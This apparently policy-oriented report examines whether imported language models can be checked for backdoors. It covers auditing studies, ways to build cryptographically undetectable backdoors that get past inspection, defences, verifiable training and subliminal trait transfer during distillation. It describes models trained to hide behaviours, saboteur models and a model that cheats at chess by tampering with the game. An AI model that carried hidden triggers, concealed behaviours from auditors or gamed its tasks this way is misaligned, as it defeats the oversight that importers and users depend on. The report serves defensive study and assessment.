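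AI systems can now do some of the work of finding hidden behaviours in other models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI investigator, running on one of Anthropic's smaller models, questioned each version and then had ten guesses at the behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts with ordinary chat, and in 58.0 per cent with the best additional tool, in which another model wrote many varied openings for the tested version to continue. Against the versions trained most effectively to conceal their behaviour, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2 per cent.

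Tools that read the models' activations did worse than the best tools that used only the models' answers. The investigators often failed to turn a relevant internal clue into the right guess. A stronger investigator might do better.

Two of the behaviours resemble what an adopting state might fear. One was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The other was praise reserved for Anthropic researchers, which works like a trigger based on the user's identity. Ordinary questioning rarely exposed this praise. A tool that made the model write the user's messages exposed it in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because the model kept generating users who said they worked for Anthropic. A model with a backdoor aimed at one ministry might similarly generate users from that ministry.

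*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which human judgement still helped. Within two hours, a researcher working with an automated auditor correctly distinguished three saboteurs, none of which had learned to hide, from two harmless models. The automated auditor's own summaries and scores pointed to only one saboteur, because incriminating conversations were lost among some 2,100 others.

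### Limiting a backdoor without finding it

An importer can take precautions that work, at least partly, whether or not it finds anything.

Rewording is the simplest. A second model rewrites every report before the sorting model sees it, so that "beside the old ropeworks" might become "next to the former rope factory". This should stop a backdoor that needs the exact phrase, but many don't need it. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token of the trigger set off the payload about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that quite different words could also set off the backdoors it studied. Rewording might also disrupt a trigger based on sentence structure or writing style, both of which *Lethe* (2025) describes, but good rewording doesn't change the topic, names or dates, so a trigger based on those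 could still work.

Rewriting each report requires an extra model run and loses some detail. That may be acceptable for sorting reports, but not for legal evidence or program code, where exact wording matters. The rewriting model could also have a backdoor.

A second precaution is to give each report to two models and send it to an officer when the models disagree. If only one of them has the ropeworks backdoor, the other will still mark the report "urgent". Suppose each model is right 92 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right about 85 per cent of the time, so officers might have to read up to 15 reports in every hundred. The police would also have to pay to run a second model.

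Comparing two models fails if both inherited the same backdoor. A Russian agency that checked Qwen against T-Bank's T-Pro, for example, would be comparing Qwen with a model built from it. Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 100,000 such derivatives on Hugging Face by March 2026, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026).

Buying the second model from another country does not guarantee independence. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by Cisco and the company VAIL, examined whether the ancestry of the American chipmaker Nvidia's Nemotron models was still detectable after Nvidia's training. Nvidia says it built some of these models from Qwen's weights, others from Llama's and others from its own.

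Cisco's method compares weights. For each of Nvidia's Nemotron models, it picked out the 15 most similar models in a catalogue of 184. Qwen models made up an average of 20.9 per cent of these neighbours for the Qwen-based Nemotron models, compared with 12.0 per cent of the catalogue. VAIL compared how models respond to fixed inputs and looked at the 100 nearest neighbours among 1,159 models. Qwen's share was 28.1 per cent for the Qwen-based models and 3.9 per cent for the Llama-based ones, compared with 14.9 per cent of the catalogue.

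So ancestry leaves traces, but these are measured as averages over groups of models and may not settle where a particular model came from. Similarity can also come from shared training data. The models that Nvidia built from its own weights scored 20.4 per cent in VAIL's test, and Nvidia has used Qwen to generate training material. Cisco points out that a model's configuration file does not help identify its origin, because Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all use the same building blocks. Even two models with unrelated weights could share a backdoor if both suppliers had collected the same poisoned web pages.

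The third precaution is to restrict what the model can do. A model on a closed network, like the one the Chinese military planned in May 2026, cannot send files to an attacker's server. A model that can only choose among three labels cannot write flawed code, but the ropeworks backdoor would still work because "no action" is one of the labels.

To catch that, officers would have to reread some of the discarded reports. If they reread a random 5 per cent, an attacker who needs only one report discarded will escape notice 95 per cent of the time. If the attacker needs twenty discarded, there is about a 64 per cent chance that officers will reread at least one of them. Checking every discarded report would be safer but would use up much of the labour the model was supposed to save.

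### Official vetting in Russia and the United States

Russia considered making inspection compulsory. A draft law from its digital ministry in spring 2026 would have created a class of "trusted" AI systems for the public sector and critical infrastructure. According to www1.ru's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini*, a system would have had to pass inspection to qualify, including by the FSB security service. Digital Watch's *Russia advances draft AI regulation framework* describes the checks as formal security verification by federal bodies responsible for protecting information.

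The ministry's draft changed substantially before parliament voted on it. The June version distinguished "sovereign" models, which a Russian company must create entirely, from "national" ones, which may include open-source components as long as the key development is Russian. Only these two kinds could run on critical infrastructure, according to www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026). The government would decide where else to require them, Interfax reported in *Правительство определит случаи обязательного применения только российских моделей ИИ* (2026).

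The State Duma, the lower house, passed the bill on 8 July. Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, called it a framework of just 13 articles and expected the first detailed rules in the autumn. Melnikova (2026), in *Госдума приняла закон о регулировании ИИ-технологий. Что нужно знать*, reported that the bill would take effect in September if the upper house approved it and the president signed it, with some provisions following on 1 March 2027.

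It is unclear whether the rewritten bill still includes FSB inspection. It requires developers of sovereign and national models to meet security requirements, and the detailed rules could bring inspection back. Police and military systems may be subject to different rules either way. The version that passed its first reading allowed other laws and presidential acts to set special rules for defence, criminal investigation and public order, as mskagency.ru reported in *Госдума одобрила законопроект о поддержке развития ИИ*.

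A model built on China's Qwen could also qualify as "national" if a Russian company's further training counted as the key development. In its account of the spring draft, www1.ru described Qwen and DeepSeek as seemingly safer than ChatGPT because they can run inside Russia without sending data abroad. Running a model locally prevents leaks to the supplier but doesn't protect against a backdoor in the weights.

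In the United States, Chang and colleagues propose that buyers demand a "model bill of materials", a list of the earlier models and other components that went into a product. Technical tests would check the supplier's account. The list would help an agency avoid comparing two models derived from the same one, or identify which of its systems came from a model later found to have a backdoor. It would not reveal a backdoor that nobody had discovered.

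### Could state inspectors do better than researchers?

State inspectors have some advantages. They can keep their methods secret. When methods are published, a supplier can download Haselhorst's code or rebuild Microsoft's scanner from the paper, then adjust a backdoor until it passes. Inspectors can also order a domestic developer to hand over its training data, which was decisive in the exercise by Marks and colleagues, but the FSB cannot order Alibaba to hand over Qwen's. If a Russian company had adapted Qwen, inspectors could examine the Russian additions thoroughly and still know little about the Chinese original.

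Passing a scan is weaker evidence that a model is safe if any backdoor in it was designed to evade scanning. Suppose inspectors think there is a 5 per cent chance that a model has a backdoor. If their scanner catches 88 per cent of backdoors and the model passes, the chance falls to about 0.6 per cent. But a foreign intelligence service could design a backdoor to evade the scanner. If the scanner catches only 20 per cent of that kind, the chance falls only to about 4 per cent. The 88 per cent figure comes from backdoors that researchers planted without trying to evade the scanner. Nobody has published a comparable figure for backdoors built by a state.

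Inspectors may have a better chance of finding a backdoor if their country's spies can learn the trigger from someone at the supplier. The inspectors could then test the model for that backdoor in minutes.

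## Can an imported model ever be proved clean?

Inspection alone cannot prove an imported model clean. Cryptographers have shown how to build models whose backdoors no feasible inspection would reveal, though so far only for simple or unusual networks. A state could get firmer assurance from a record it can check of how the supplier trained the model, or from a way of using the model that gives correct answers even if it has a backdoor, but neither exists yet for large language models.

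### Undetectability as a game

A supplier can design a backdoor to pass known scanners. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, asked whether a backdoor could escape every feasible search, including methods nobody has invented yet. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company can secretly get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, and it sells this service to applicants.

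They define undetectability through a game. A referee tosses a coin and gives an examiner either an honestly trained model or one with a backdoor, and the examiner has to say which it is. The examiner's skill is called the advantage:

advantage = | P(says "backdoor" when there is one) − P(says "backdoor" when there is none) |

Guessing gives an advantage of 0, and a perfect examiner has an advantage of 1. An examiner with an advantage of 0.12 is right 56 per cent of the time. A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient examiner does noticeably better than guessing. "Efficient" rules out methods that would take impossibly long, such as trying every secret key. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve efficiently, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

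The game has a black-box and a white-box version. According to *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), the white-box examiner receives both the weights and the training data. Importers rarely get the training data.

### A trigger that only the key-holder can write

The black-box result uses digital signatures, which prove that a message came from a particular person. The sender signs each message with a secret key and publishes a second key that anyone can use to check the signature. The signature depends on both the message and the secret key, so changing one word of the message makes the signature invalid. Someone who has the public key and has seen many signed messages still cannot sign a new one.

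Goldwasser and colleagues add a signature check to an ordinary classifier. The check treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature. Almost every ordinary input fails the check, so the model gives its normal answer. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. In the police example, the message could be the text of a report and the signature a long reference number at the bottom. The number would be different for every report, unlike the phrase "beside the old ropeworks".

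Guessing such a number is hopeless, because forging a signature at a common level of security takes about 2^128 attempts. At a billion attempts a second, that would take about 10^22 years.

The researchers proved that this works for any classifier, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. An examiner who can only question the model will not find an input on which the tampered model and the original differ. A state that uses a hosted model can only question it, so it cannot rule out a backdoor of this kind.

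The victim also cannot reuse the trigger, because officers who intercepted a triggered report would have a valid signature for that report only. This would matter to a supplier whose own country uses the same open-weight model. If the trigger were a fixed phrase, a victim who discovered it could use it against users in the supplier's country.

An importer with the weights is better placed. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the signature check is in plain view in the weights, and they think inspectors could easily find it. Finding it would not let inspectors write a valid trigger, but it would be enough to reject the model, because an ordinary model has no reason to check signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the check, but they showed that some versions fit into a network only four layers deep, so a check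 could take up very little of a large model.

Fine-tuning might not remove the signature check. Training changes weights in whichever direction reduces the model's mistakes, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can rebuild a network, with one extra layer, so that no such direction exists. The rebuilt network gives the same answers as before, and training does not change it. A police force would notice if its model learned nothing from 5,000 reports. But most natural versions of the signature check resist training in this way on their own, so an attacker might be able to protect the check while leaving the rest of the model trainable.

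### Backdoors that stay hidden from white-box inspection

The white-box result covers much simpler networks. One version uses random Fourier features, a method for training a network with a single hidden layer. The trainer fills this layer with random numbers and never changes them. Training only decides how much weight to give each of the layer's outputs. The network's answer is

h(x) = sign of Σ w_i · cos(2π(g_i · x + b_i))

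Here x is the input, g_i and b_i are the random numbers, and w_i are the trained weights. A positive sum might mean "approve" and a negative one "reject".

A dishonest trainer picks a secret key k and chooses every g_i so that g_i · k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to any input then shifts each cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign. The sum changes sign too, and the answer flips. The g_i look random to anyone who does not know k. Telling them apart from truly random numbers is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and the newest kinds of encryption rely on the difficulty of those same problems.

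The trainer follows the agreed method on the agreed data and cheats only when picking the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues built a similar backdoor for another type of network with one hidden layer. Finding that backdoor would require solving a problem called sparse PCA, which means spotting a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

These backdoors have serious weaknesses as weapons. Anyone who sees the same input with and without the key can subtract one from the other to get k, then flip any other answer. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that in the random Fourier version, an outsider without the key can fool the model even more effectively than the key-holder, so a supplier would gain no special power from that version and have little reason to plant it.

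The 2022 results do not settle whether today's language models can be proved clean. The black-box result would apply to Qwen if the police used it only to sort reports, because it would then be a classifier. The white-box result would still not apply, because a language model has many layers and training changes all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues also did not establish whether their white-box backdoors could survive further training. Nobody has proved either that a backdoor in an ordinary language model could escape every white-box inspection or that inspection would find it.

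### Closer to real networks

Bogdanov and colleagues extended the white-box result to networks with many layers, under three conditions. The first layer must be random and untrained, and must compress the input into fewer numbers. The later layers must not greatly stretch or shrink the differences between inputs. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, such as the pixel values of a digital image. The trainer can then plant a secret change that, when added to any input, leaves the network's output almost the same. An attacker might use this to make a security system report a false match or miss a real one.

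If a model's first layer compresses n numbers to m, even an examiner with unlimited computing power would have an advantage of only about √(m/n) in telling a backdoored model from a clean one. The backdoor's strength, meaning how much closer the key-holder can bring two outputs than anyone else can, grows roughly as 2^(n/m). If the layer compresses 10,000 numbers to 100, the examiner's advantage is about 0.1 and the backdoor's strength is about 2^100, leaving out smaller factors. A company could also use the same secret key honestly, to prove that it trained the model.

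In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) added a faint pattern to a small part of the weights of ordinary, already trained image classifiers and covered it with random noise. On a standard set of small photographs, the attack succeeded 93.5 to 99.6 per cent of the time, and accuracy on clean images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Three existing detectors had an average advantage over random guessing of 0.12 across all tests.

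Their proof shows only that an examiner cannot tell the backdoored model from a clean one with similar noise added. Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training would not produce such a noisy model. The proof therefore does not rule out inspectors noticing the noise and rejecting the model because of it.

Eggen and colleagues plant a backdoor without the noise. Every image classifier learns internal directions that separate one category from another, and their method strengthens one of these. None of the five defences tested could neutralise the backdoor without making the model useless. They conjecture that it is undetectable but have not proved it. They also argue that every trained network contains directions an attacker could exploit. If they are right, a "clean" model still has such weaknesses, but nobody has deliberately strengthened one.

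*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) contains the most far-reaching theorem for language models. Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it does the same job but nobody can understand how. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that suppliers obfuscate all their models before release to protect trade secrets. If the obfuscation is strong enough, no efficient examiner can tell a clean model from a backdoored one, even with access to the weights. As with the signature check, seeing one trigger does not help anyone make another. To extend this result to language models, the researchers use steganography, which hides a message in innocent-looking text. A signature could then be hidden in the wording of a police report instead of appearing as a suspicious number at the bottom.

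Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider this form of obfuscation far from practical. A state can also protect itself by refusing any model that arrives obfuscated, since suppliers publish models such as Qwen and Llama as ordinary weights.

Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. According to Eggen and colleagues, no efficient search can elicit the payload from these models, even with full access to the weights, but the backdoor is not fully undetectable. Inspectors might therefore find a backdoor without ever learning what it did. They could reject the model on that basis, but a ministry already using it would not know from the inspection what harm it had suffered.

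### When can a defender win?

A defender who hasn't found a backdoor may still be able to catch its trigger when it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as another game. The attacker starts with an honest function and a randomly chosen input, the trigger, and must build a function that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the original on at most a small fraction ε of inputs. The defender sees a function and one input, and must decide whether that input is a trigger.

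If attackers could choose their own triggers, as a real supplier can, defence would be impossible in this game. Random triggers are more realistic for a supplier that wants to be able to hide any report that later turns out to matter.

With unlimited computing power, the defender wins with probability of about 1 − c·d·ε, as long as this is above one half. Here c is a constant and d measures how complicated the functions can be. The defender trains many copies of the suspect function, each on random examples of its behaviour, and takes a majority vote of their outputs on the suspicious input. A very rare trigger is hard to find by testing, but it will also almost never be among the examples, so most of the copies will not have learned the backdoor.

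With realistic computing power, the method works for any type of function that a program can learn efficiently. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, are even easier to defend. An exception for one input usually needs an unusually long series of questions, so the defender can detect it by counting them. But Christiano and colleagues also proved that, if strong obfuscation is possible, no efficient defence works for all logic circuits of moderate size. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so under the same assumption no efficient defence can work for every network, though one might still work for the networks that companies actually train.

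Attackers also face limits. Kaneko proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) that a backdoor cannot have the kind of protection a digital signature has if it enters a model only through the labels on poisoned examples. The training process has to learn the backdoor's rule from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same process and learn it too.

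Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights. When the trigger rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When the rule depended on a key cryptographically hard to recover, the attacker could not plant the backdoor and the defender could not reconstruct the rule.

An outsider who can only poison examples in this way therefore cannot plant a signature check, but a supplier can, because it can write to the weights directly. The proof also offers an importer little help before an attack. Kaneko's defender needs many triggered inputs, and the result concerns working out the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

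### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a user might remove a backdoor without detecting it. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. The approach comes from a method computer scientists developed in the 1980s for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts two-digit numbers and keeps only the last two digits of each result. It gets 15 per cent of questions wrong, and someone has made sure that 20 + 30 is one of them. The user picks a random number, say 57, and asks for 20 + 57, which is 77, and 30 − 57, which is 73 because the count wraps round from 0 to 99. The user then asks for 77 + 73 and gets 50, the right answer to 20 + 30, without having asked the sabotaged question.

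If the other errors are scattered at random, all three answers will be right about 61 per cent of the time. Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes a wrong final answer very unlikely.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues adapted this to AI models. Their methods only ask the model questions, so in principle they would work on hosted models too. But they need two conditions:

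- The model must be accurate on average, which the user can check with a sample of cases.
- The correct answers must follow a fairly simple mathematical pattern. The proofs cover patterns close to a linear formula, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a group that includes shallow decision trees. They also assume that the user knows how the inputs are distributed.

Even in the linear case, the method loses accuracy. To guarantee an answer within δ of the right one, the basic version needs a model that is within δ/(20n) on most inputs, where n is the number of features in each input. With 100 features, the model has to be 2,000 times more accurate than the guaranteed answer. An improved version loses less accuracy if the random errors in the real-world data are not malicious.

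In the researchers' example, a tax office buys a model to flag suspicious returns. The supplier can get a fraudulent return through by having the taxpayer write an address slightly differently. If the correct risk score were nearly a linear function of the figures on the form, the tax office could remove the backdoor. This is much harder for a model that labels police reports, because nobody knows how to replace a report of a theft with several random reports whose correct labels would reveal the right label for the original.

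Rewording a report, the precaution described earlier, is similar to this method but weaker, because it tries inputs close to the suspicious one and an attacker can corrupt the model's answers to all of those. In the 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that averaging over nearby inputs can work, but only if the defender knows roughly how much a trigger changes the input. The newer method uses inputs from the whole range, where a model that is accurate on average must usually be right.

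### Proving how the supplier trained the model

An importer could also ask for evidence of how the supplier made the model. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. The supplier first publishes a digital fingerprint of the weights or training data, so that it cannot swap them later. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of proof, which would help an importer in different ways.

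| What the supplier proves | What the importer gains | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An answer came from the committed model | A hosted supplier cannot secretly switch models | The committed model may have a backdoor |
| Every training step used the committed data and weights | The supplier cannot hide extra training | The declared data may contain poison |
| The finished model has a certain property, such as a test score | The supplier cannot exaggerate the model's quality | The test may not contain the trigger |

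*zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a finished model's committed weights achieve a claimed score on chosen text. The computation needed for this kind of proof does not depend on how long the training took. But a model can contain a backdoor that does not affect that score.

Proving every training step is much more demanding. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training runs for a long time, often involves randomness, and takes vastly more computation than answering a question. Most early research dealt with simple models, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025). One later method takes just under a second to prove each update of a model with ten million weights. If the time grew in proportion to size, proving a single update of Kimi K3 could take about three days.

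*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that needs less computation because it relies on spot checks. As the model trains, a program records fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after each update. It links the entries so that changing one breaks the chain, and it reruns a random 1 per cent of the updates to confirm the results. On a model with 2.02 billion weights, this made training at most 19 per cent slower and used at most 11 per cent more memory. That overhead is practical, but Kimi K3 has more than a thousand times as many weights.

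The method caught nearly all tampering at the levels that earlier studies had found effective for poisoning. In those tests, the researchers spread the tampering evenly through the training, but a saboteur might concentrate it in a few updates. If only a rerun can expose a false update, rerunning 1 per cent of the updates has a 90 per cent chance of missing all the false ones if there are ten, but less than a 1 per cent chance if there are 500. Checking more updates would improve the chance of detection but take more computing.

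The practical version also assumes that the trainer cannot tamper with the checking program, which runs on the trainer's machines. Liu and Sharma designed it to make published research more trustworthy, but an intelligence service with access to the supplier's computers would be much harder to defend against than a dishonest researcher.

Even a perfect record of the training steps would not reveal the white-box backdoor from 2022, because the trainer follows every step correctly and cheats only in choosing the random numbers. Showing the buyer those numbers afterwards does not help, since they look random. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the buyer could supply the numbers, that the trainer could prove it drew them properly, or that several servers could generate them together, which works if at least one server is honest.

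All of this is easiest when the buyer decides how to train the model and only rents the computing power. But importing states are usually buying the supplier's expertise as well. Even if Alibaba could prove which documents it had used to train Qwen, the buyer would still have to judge whether they were harmless. The number lists that gave a model a hidden habit of answering in German show how difficult that can be. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, a proof can keep the data secret but not the training method. Suppliers may therefore refuse to take part.

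Proofs of fine-tuning may arrive sooner where only a small LoRA correction changes, but they would not cover the supplier's original training.

### Training a replacement from scratch

A state can avoid the supplier's weights by training its own model. Most states import general-purpose language models because of the cost of training one, but a model for a narrow task may cost much less. For example, a police force with a large archive of reports labelled by its officers could train a small classifier to sort new ones.

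Such a model would probably be worse at handling slang or unusual events. Someone could still sabotage it through the archive or the training software, but the state could investigate both. If the police used text from the web to teach the model general language skills, they would bring back the risk of poisoned pages.

### What could a certificate promise?

A certificate could record how a particular model was trained. It would have to identify the weights by their cryptographic hash, list the training data, name who generated the random numbers used in training, and give the share of training updates that an independent checker had rerun. A buyer could then work out which kinds of tampering remained possible.

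A certificate could also put a limit on how often the model fails. If inspectors test 3,000 randomly chosen reports and the model wrongly discards none, they can be 95 per cent confident that it wrongly discards fewer than about one in a thousand reports of that kind. But the limit holds only for reports that resemble the sample, and an attacker would write a report unlike those tested. To cover deliberate triggers, the certificate would need to rely on something like the self-correcting method, which works only for simple tasks, or on a rule that an officer rereads every discarded report.

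If the FSB examined Qwen's weights and approved them, its certificate would show Russian agencies only that the FSB had found nothing with the methods it had.

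## Can hidden traits pass to a state that copies a foreign model by distillation?

Hidden traits can pass from a foreign model to a domestic copy, but in experiments they pass strongly only when both models start from the same weights. The Chinese companies that copied Claude did not have its weights, so their models would pick up mainly what Claude's answers visibly contain. That would include a political slant that appears in many answers, but almost certainly not a backdoor whose trigger the copier never uses in a prompt.

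### How a list of numbers can carry a preference

In ordinary distillation, a student model learns what the teacher model's answers contain. If the answers praise a government, the student will praise it too, and anyone who reads the training data can predict this.

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered another channel, which they called subliminal learning. They told a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the model on the rest. After this training the copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before.

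Harmful behaviour can pass in the same way. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher on insecure code, which tends to make a model behave harmfully in general, and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the number lists it generated. Students trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful replies to innocent questions nearly 10 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none.

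The effect depends on a shared starting point. The love of owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, as Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, recount. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain why, and a simplified version fits in two lines. Suppose teacher and student start with identical weights, and the teacher's trait comes from a small change to them, Δ_T. One small training step towards the teacher's answers changes the student's weights by

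Δ_S ≈ η JᵀJ Δ_T

Here η is the step size, J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes, and Jᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. The agreement between the two changes is then

Δ_S · Δ_T ≈ η ‖J Δ_T‖²

Because a square cannot be negative, imitating the teacher never moves the student away from it, whatever the questions are about. The student copies faint oddities in the teacher's choice of numbers, and the weights behind those oddities also affect what the student says about owls. A student with different starting weights has a different table, so the product could be negative and imitation could move the student away from the teacher. The proof covers only one small training step and does not show how strong the effect will be.

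How strongly a hidden trait passes to the student depends heavily on how the copier trains it. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3 per cent of the time when they retrained all its weights, and 87 per cent of the time when they trained only a LoRA correction one column wide. They suspect that such limits push the student towards simple changes, such as a preference for cats, that account for many small oddities in the lists. A ministry that uses LoRA to save money could therefore take in more of a hidden trait than one that pays for full retraining.

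### Copying from a different family of models

Dubiński and colleagues tested the shared-start condition with a skill instead of a preference. They trained a Qwen model to count letters in a string of words, then had it answer thousands of unrelated instructions. A student that started as the same Qwen model improved its letter-counting score from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent after training on those answers. A student from Nvidia's Nemotron family went from 9.8 to 9.5 per cent after training on the same answers, although it could learn the skill, since training directly on letter counting raised its score to 80.9 per cent.

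Other researchers have found some transfer between families. Feng and colleagues report that it is weak. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that preferences for trees and colours passed through number lists between Pythia and OLMo, two families of small research models with different starting weights. The combined results were statistically significant, so they were unlikely to be due to chance, but significance does not show that the effect was large.

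*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns a steering vector from the numbers. A steering vector is a fixed change to a model's internal activity, and the right one has much the same effect as telling the model to love owls. Part of the vector is specific to each model, so it has little effect on other models. This explanation also predicts which traits fail to pass. Steering the model directly could not make it prefer raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and those preferences did not pass through training data either. The explanation may be incomplete, because the best vector that Dubiński and colleagues could find raised letter counting only to 48.8 per cent, well short of their student.

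A related effect, phantom transfer, does cross between model families. A teacher model with a preference, such as a fondness for the United Kingdom, answers everyday instructions. Rule-based filters and an AI judge then remove every answer that refers to the country. Feng and colleagues cite later work that found subtle traces of the preference in the remaining text, which people and AI judges could often identify by reading. Phantom transfer is therefore probably closer to ordinary copying than to the owl experiment.

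A model can learn from the visible content of another model's outputs even if the two don't share a base model. DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama and the PLA model trained on GPT-3.5's summaries both learned this way. If GPT-3.5 had habitually left certain facts out of its summaries, the PLA's model would probably have learned to leave them out too.

### A trigger that nobody types

Suppose a foreign company hosts the police model with the "old ropeworks" backdoor, and a domestic developer copies it by training a student model on its answers to 100 million questions. If the phrase turns up in one question in a billion, there is about a 10 per cent chance that any of the developer's questions contains it. The police model answers all the other questions properly, so the student learns to sort reports properly.

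A single triggered answer would probably not be enough. Souly and colleagues used 250 poisoned documents to plant their backdoors, though they were training models from scratch. If distillation also needed 250 examples, the trigger phrase would have to appear in one question in 400,000. The ropeworks is very unlikely to come up that often, but it is quite possible for a broader trigger, such as any mention of a border dispute. A general disposition doesn't depend on a rare trigger, because the teacher model shows it whenever the subject allows.

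Through subliminal learning, a copied model could in principle inherit a trigger that never appeared in the copier's prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen model to answer in French whenever a question included a woman's name, and it did so 95.5 per cent of the time. They then had it write lists of numbers, without any names or French, and trained student models on those lists. The students answered in French 23.5 per cent of the time when a question included a woman's name, and never when it included a man's name or no name. The rate in individual students ranged from 15.0 to 38.8 per cent.

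The experiment's conditions favoured the attacker. The students and the teacher started as the same model, and the researchers kept only the half of the lists most typical of the backdoored teacher. The students also learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens, whereas a company copying a hosted model usually gets only the finished text. When the researchers used text alone, with a different teacher, they needed 4.5 million lists, and the rate reached 17.0 per cent before falling to 8.5 per cent by the end of training. The trigger was also a woman's name, which is much broader than a phrase about a ropeworks, and the experiment did not test such a phrase.

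A general tendency passed to students more strongly than a conditional rule did. Dubiński and colleagues pushed another Qwen model to cheat in a chess game that it could win only by tampering with the program. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model. The two experiments used different models, so their figures are not strictly comparable, but the difference between their results makes sense. A general tendency can affect everything the teacher writes, including its numbers, while a conditional rule can leave its ordinary output almost unchanged and so give a student less to pick up.

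An attacker who relied on this channel would have trouble passing on only the intended preference. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that student models of a teacher that favours one city also tend to favour other cities in the same region, and that preferences for animals and colours show the same pattern. A supplier that wanted a copied model to favour one separatist region might find that it favoured neighbouring regions too, which would be easier to notice.

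The effect also occurs in models that process images as well as text. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), preferences for particular faces passed between such models through numerical answers to an unrelated visual task. Its strength varied widely with the model and the preference. A police force that trained a camera system on another model's output would have reason to care if the two models shared a starting point.

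### Can the copier clean the data?

Reading lists of numbers will not reveal a trait they carry. Diluting them with clean lists may not stop the trait from passing to the copy. Feng and colleagues found that more lists from the same teacher strengthened the transfer, as long as the added lists were not repeats. When Clarke and colleagues added clean lists, a hidden habit of answering in German became stronger.

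Distilling from several teachers looks more promising. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method for cases where a developer has several datasets for the same task and only a minority of them carry the trait. The model then answers by consensus, which keeps the trait from showing, although the model may still have learned it. A Chinese company that copies several American models might use this method, because a trait that only Claude had would appear in only a minority of the datasets.

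Defenders can also change the training. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared rewording the data, freezing some of the student's layers, and using a modified procedure called liminal training. Liminal training worked most consistently. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) limit how far the student can move toward a particular trait. This requires measuring the trait, so a ministry would have to guess which trait to look for. On present evidence, the simplest precaution is to start the student from a different model family than the teacher's.

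### What Chinese companies have copied

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying American models on an industrial scale. They say the companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government is probably aware of it. The agencies consider this copying the core of the companies' strategy, and say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

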